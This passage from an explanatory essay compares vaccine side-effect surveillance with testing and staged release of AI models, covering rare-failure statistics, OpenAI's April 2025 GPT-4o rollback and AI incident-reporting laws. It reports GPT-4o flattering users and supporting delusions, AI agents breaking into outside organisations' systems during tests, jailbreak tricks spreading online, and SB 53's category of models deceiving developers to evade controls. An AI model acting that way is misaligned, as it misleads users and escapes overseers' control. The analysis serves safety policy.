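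*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the estimated rate of a rare behaviour can depend on the chosen prompts. The method needs no access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers could test commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It turns random numbers into strings of tokens and searches in stages for those that produce extremely long replies, using as few as 200 tests. The estimated rates varied substantially when the researchers used a different model to generate the strings. They therefore say their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but don't estimate how often real users will see extremely long replies.

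### Could these methods have found a harm like TTS?

Suppose an AI failure is as rare as TTS after Janssen's vaccine, at 3.8 cases per million conversations, and nobody has described it or its trigger. A tester can sample a million replies. If the failure is random and equally likely with every prompt, sampling 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each gives a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 3.8 prompts in a million always trigger it and the rest never do, the same test has only a 0.4% chance. Sampling one reply to each of a million different prompts would give a 98% chance in both cases.

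Testing a new prompt is therefore at least as likely to reveal an unknown failure as sampling another reply to an old one. VITT depends on both the patient's genes and chance. An AI failure may likewise depend on both the prompt and chance. A tester who doesn't know how much each matters would do best to use as many different realistic prompts as possible.

The straight-line forecast would not help if only the trigger prompts could cause the failure. Every other prompt would have an elicitation probability of zero, so testers would have no scores to draw a line through. Importance sampling would not help much either, because testers wouldn't know which failure to make more common. They could aim at a broad category such as "harmful advice", but the altered model would then mostly produce the kinds of harmful advice they already knew about.

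A test must also recognize a failure when it occurs. Investigators in Janssen's trial examined a patient with TTS and attributed the illness to something else, and an AI grader with a list of known failures could make the same mistake. OpenAI's audit looks for new kinds of failure, but it would probably miss one that occurred in 3.8 per million conversations. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would need ten cases to detect a new failure. At that rate, its 700,000 conversations would include 2.7 cases on average, and the chance of ten or more would be less than 1 in 1,000.

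These methods would become much more useful once someone had recognised the first case of a failure. Testers could build an altered model that fails in the same way, use it to estimate the original model's failure rate from a few hundred or a few thousand replies, and check whether a repair had lowered that rate. A maker of a redesigned adenovirus vaccine would have to wait for hundreds of thousands of injections to learn whether the redesign had made the side effect rarer.

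## Where the comparison between vaccines and AI systems holds and where it fails

Health authorities accept that vaccine trials will miss rare harms, and they rely on surveillance to find them later. AI companies could similarly test a new model as well as they can, release it to a few users, watch for failures, and give it to everyone only if they find no serious ones.

This plan works only if real use reveals failures that the tests missed, someone recognises them while there are still few, the company can stop the release, and the failures that happen before it stops are tolerable. All four conditions held fairly well for Janssen's vaccine, whose use American officials paused after six cases of clots among 6.8 million recipients. They also hold for many everyday AI failures, but not for the worst ones.

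### A release in three stages

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot. The company routes 1% of them to a new model for a week, 10% for another week, and then all of them. Users and automatic graders together flag one failure in ten. The company recognises the problem after ten flagged cases, or about 100 failures, and then needs three days to confirm it and withdraw the model. The second and third columns of the table assume that the release continues as planned.

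| Failure rate | Failures in the week at 1% | Failures in the week at 10% | Stage at which the company recognises the problem | Total failures by withdrawal | Total if everyone gets the model at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 700 | 7,000 | 1% | 400 | 30,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70 | 700 | 10% | 400 | 3,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 7 | 70 | 100% | 400 | 400 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.7 | 7 | 100% | 130 | 130 |

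At 1 in 100,000, the first week produces about seven flagged cases, and there is only a 17% chance of ten or more. The company recognises the problem on the first day at 10%, and another 300 failures happen before it withdraws the model. The general formula is

failures before withdrawal ≈ *k* ÷ *s* + *p* × *N* × *u* × *d*

where *k* is the number of flagged cases needed, *s* the share of failures flagged, *p* the failure rate, *N* the number of conversations a day, *u* the share of them that go to the new model, and *d* the days needed to react.

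A staged release greatly reduces the number of failures that happen while the company is reacting to a problem, but not the number needed to recognise it. These stages are too short to help with failures of 1 in 1 million or rarer, because the company would have to stay at the 1% stage for about 100 days to recognise a 1-in-1-million failure. Better monitoring also helps with rare failures. If users and graders flagged half of the failures instead of a tenth, the company would need only 20 days.

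In a staged release, a company that picks the 1% at random can use everyone else as a comparison group. Vaccination campaigns lacked this advantage because no government randomised its rollout. Detecting a doubling of a 1-in-100,000 failure takes about 2.35 million conversations with each model, which this chatbot would reach in under three days. A real comparison would take longer, because this estimate assumes that the graders catch every failure and raise no false alarms.

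### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within a week because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched how people used the model over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

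OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had also supported delusions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only a third of them opened ChatGPT between Friday and Monday, the update reached more than 160 million people, over 20 times as many as had received Janssen's vaccine before the American pause.

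A larger test would not have helped, because the failure wasn't rare. OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured flattery, much as Janssen did not routinely measure platelets in its large trial. OpenAI did run an A/B test, which compares two versions of a model on small groups of users, and the users liked the new one. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update, so the new version was likely to do well.

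Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its test results looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for flattery, to let such problems block a release, and in some cases to try new models on volunteers first.

The episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model quickly, but much weaker evidence that watching users will reveal rare failures. Flattery is easy to notice, and so many people saw it that weekend that they could compare examples online. If only 1 user in 100,000 gets a bad answer, that user will probably assume it was a fluke.

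### How AI failures differ from side effects

A vaccine's side effects nearly always harm only the person who had the injection. There have been exceptions, such as the live polio virus in Cutter's vaccine, which spread from some vaccinated children to their relatives, but blood clots and heart inflammation aren't contagious. An AI model can harm people who have never used it, for example by helping a user break into their bank accounts. Limiting a model to 1% of users therefore doesn't limit the harm to those users. Keeping the model unreleased may not prevent harm to outsiders either. In 2026, during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations.

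Side effects also occur more or less independently from person to person, whereas copies of an AI model share the same flaws. Suppose that thousands of agents read the same news site every day, and that a certain kind of page makes them all delete their users' files. If such a page appears about once every ten weeks, there will probably be no failures during a two-week trial. For this failure, the trial provides only two weekly observations, even though its 77 million conversations would look like overwhelming evidence of safety. By the rule of three, two weeks without such a page exclude only rates above about 1.5 pages a week.

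Because every copy of a model has the same flaws, AI failures are easier to study than vaccine side effects. Engineers can give any copy the input that caused a failure, find out what went wrong and test a fix the same day, whereas researchers needed five years to work out what causes VITT, the rare clotting disorder that followed some COVID-19 vaccinations.

Many people deliberately try to make chatbots misbehave, whereas nobody tries to get a blood clot from a vaccine. When hobbyists and researchers publish what they find, the company learns about failures that ordinary users would rarely encounter, but criminals have no reason to report a trick that works. The failure rate can also change suddenly. If 1 conversation in 10 million contains a trick that gets around the model's safety training, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day fails about ten times a day. If someone posts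 the trick online and 1 conversation in 10,000 then contains it, the chatbot fails 10,000 times a day, and an estimate that was accurate the week before is too low by a factor of 1,000.

Frequent updates make it hard to build up a safety record. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, the company in the example would replace its model before it had spent 100 days at the 1% stage. Vaccine researchers could add up cases for most of 2021 because the product stayed the same. Evidence about an old model is still some evidence about its successor, but small changes can interact. OpenAI thought that each change in the April update looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes together may have caused the flattery. However, a company that updates often can repair a known fault within days, while a vaccine maker would need new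 trials.

The greatest advantage AI systems have over vaccines is that they can be withdrawn more completely, provided the model runs on the company's own computers. Officials can stop further injections, but people who were just vaccinated remain at risk for weeks. A withdrawn model can do nothing more, though some of its effects will last. For example, a user who stopped taking a medicine on the model's advice may still be ill.

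Companies lose this ability if they publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then run a copy. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that countless such models are already free to download and alter. A developer could offer the model through its own website for several months and publish the weights only if it finds no serious failures. This would be sensible, but it can't show what will happen once other people retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

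### Counting uses and defining failures

Vaccine surveillance depends on knowing how many doses people received, on written case definitions and on reports that doctors have to file. AI companies could measure use better than health authorities do, because a company that runs its own model can count every conversation. Where its privacy rules allow, it can also reread the conversations that went wrong.

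Outsiders usually can't calculate how often a chatbot fails. Health authorities publish vaccine doses by product, age and sex, so a researcher who learns of 50 cases of a side effect can calculate a rate. A researcher who collects 50 bad replies from a chatbot generally doesn't know whether they came from a million conversations or a billion. Users may not even know which version they had, whereas a vaccination record normally gives the product and the batch. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 ChatGPT update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes included too little about the changes.

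Definitions of AI misbehaviour also exist, but mostly within individual companies. OpenAI gives its graders written descriptions so that different reviewers count the same thing, as the Brighton Collaboration's case definition does for Guillain-Barré syndrome. If another company describes the same misbehaviour differently, nobody can meaningfully compare the two companies' rates or combine their case counts.

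### Laws on reporting AI incidents

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed ways for the state to gather evidence about AI. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, these included outside audits and adverse event reporting, a standard practice in medicine. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require some reports.

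| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | makers of frontier models | makers of frontier models |
| What | serious incidents | critical safety incidents | critical safety incidents |
| To whom | the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | the Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
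| How fast | without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent danger to life | no separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to public safety authorities |
| Status | duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | in force since January 2026 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both American laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, so its reporting duty can cover smaller models. Under EU law, a "serious incident" includes a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives them 2 days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity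 breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

California's definition is much narrower. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, steals them or alters them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning broadly that a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, a crime by the model or its escape from control kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage;
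- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Suppose a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to 54 people in separate conversations and eight of them died, matching the numbers of clotting cases and deaths after Janssen's vaccine in the United States. Its maker would probably have nothing to report under California's law, because no single incident harmed more than 50 people and nobody lost control of the model. The law is meant to warn officials about catastrophes, and it would do little to reveal rare failures that harm people one at a time, the kind that vaccine surveillance is best at finding. The EU's definition is better suited to revealing such failures.

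The American laws also differ from vaccine reporting in how they treat cause. US health care providers had to report deaths after a COVID-19 vaccination whatever the cause. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so it must first decide that its model was involved. An AI company could make the same honest mistake that Janssen's investigators made with their case of TTS, and report nothing. New York's rule is a little safer because, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) explains, a company must also report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident occurred.

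Members of the public can also report incidents. In California they use the same online portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's reports cover the same four points, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Those points don't include the number of times people had used the model, so officials can't calculate an incident rate from the reports alone.

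California keeps the reports confidential, and from January 2027 it will publish anonymised totals once a year. Secrecy is justified in part because a detailed report might teach others how to repeat an attack. But doctors in several countries recognised TTS by comparing individual patients, and yearly totals would not allow such comparisons. The totals will also often arrive after the company has replaced the model.

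In August 2026, a state emergency official told California lawmakers that the break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Mission Local. The chair of the committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The public learned of the incident because the companies involved chose to disclose it. OpenAI then asked California to require developers to monitor models, during training and testing, for attempts to get past other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

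The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The state has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

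### Licensing AI models like drugs

Some researchers think that reports after the fact are not enough, and that AI companies should need permission before release, as drug companies do. *Safe before Sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, proposed that developers of the most capable models should have to prove to a regulator that a model is safe enough to release. The regulator should also be able to examine the evidence itself and keep checking after release.

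*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) describes control over market entry as the FDA's greatest power. Drug companies run expensive trials because they can't sell the drug otherwise, and the trials produce knowledge that the market alone would not. The report treats the FDA more as a source of lessons than as a template, partly because it is hard to say what "effective" means for a product with no single purpose.

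Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that simply copying drug approval would work. A drug has a fixed formula and a stated use, while a model has many uses and other companies can build on it or change it. Regulators also know much less about what harms to expect from a model, and those harms can spread beyond the user. Carpenter and Ezell remain open to approval, and suggest that better testing and experience with lighter rules could make it more practical. Other critics worry that licences would delay useful products and protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford the process.

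California has chosen a middle course. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma", since early rules may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, but it makes them publish these and gives the state some power to check. The state has since moved closer to licensing. In September 2026 it created a system for registering AI auditors, though it doesn't require companies to hire one, and the governor ordered officials to consider placing independent verifiers inside AI companies (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Illinois will require independent audits from 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). In November, California recommended new legislation with safety standards, continuing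 oversight and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

The history of the COVID-19 vaccines gives only limited support to either side. The FDA could refuse authorisation, but the trials were too small to reveal TTS or myocarditis, and the tests required for an AI licence would miss rare failures for the same reason. A licence would be useful mainly for the conditions a regulator could attach to it. The FDA set its two-month rule and demanded plans for later monitoring. An AI regulator could similarly set a minimum time at the 1% stage and require companies to share the number of conversations and the failures they found.

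Frequent updates would be a practical problem, because a regulator that took six months to review each one would always be reviewing an old model. Flu vaccines offer a partial solution, since the FDA approves their almost yearly strain changes without another large trial. A similar short review might suit most AI updates, but developers can misjudge how much an update will change a model, as OpenAI did when it expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle.

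### When one failure would be a catastrophe

Monitoring after release detects a problem only after some failures have happened. In the example, the company recognised the problem after about 100 failures. That many failures are acceptable if the model makes up a restaurant, and perhaps if it gives bad tax advice, but not if a single failure could kill thousands of people, for instance by giving a capable terrorist the missing steps for making a dangerous virus.

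Releasing the model to a small share of users first gives little protection here. In a service with 500 million weekly users, a first stage of 1% is 5 million people. If the model fails this way once in 10 million conversations, there is a 50% chance of at least one failure in the first week of that stage. If the 5 million are chosen at random, they would include about 1% of the would-be terrorists, and one who got the instructions would not report it.

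More testing can't rule out rare catastrophic failures either. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with an AI system, keeping the chance of a catastrophe below 1% a year requires a failure rate under about 1 in 3.7 trillion conversations. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take 11 trillion test conversations without a failure, as many as the public would have in 300 years.

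Supporters of staged release can reply that smaller failures often precede catastrophes. A model that will one day help with a serious attack may first help with many small ones, and a closely watched release to vetted users could reveal these better than a laboratory test. This is a good reason to investigate near misses, as airlines do. But a company can't count on the small failures coming first, or on someone recognising them.

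The alternative is to test what a model can do, rather than how often it does so. If experts spend weeks trying to get a working weapon design from a model with its safeguards switched off, and fail because the model lacks the capability, then a billion ordinary conversations are very unlikely to produce one by accident. This test can justify far more confidence than a random sample with no failures, because it relies on a reason why the failure can't happen. Once a model is capable enough to help, that reason no longer holds. The company must then rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests, and must estimate how often those safeguards fail.
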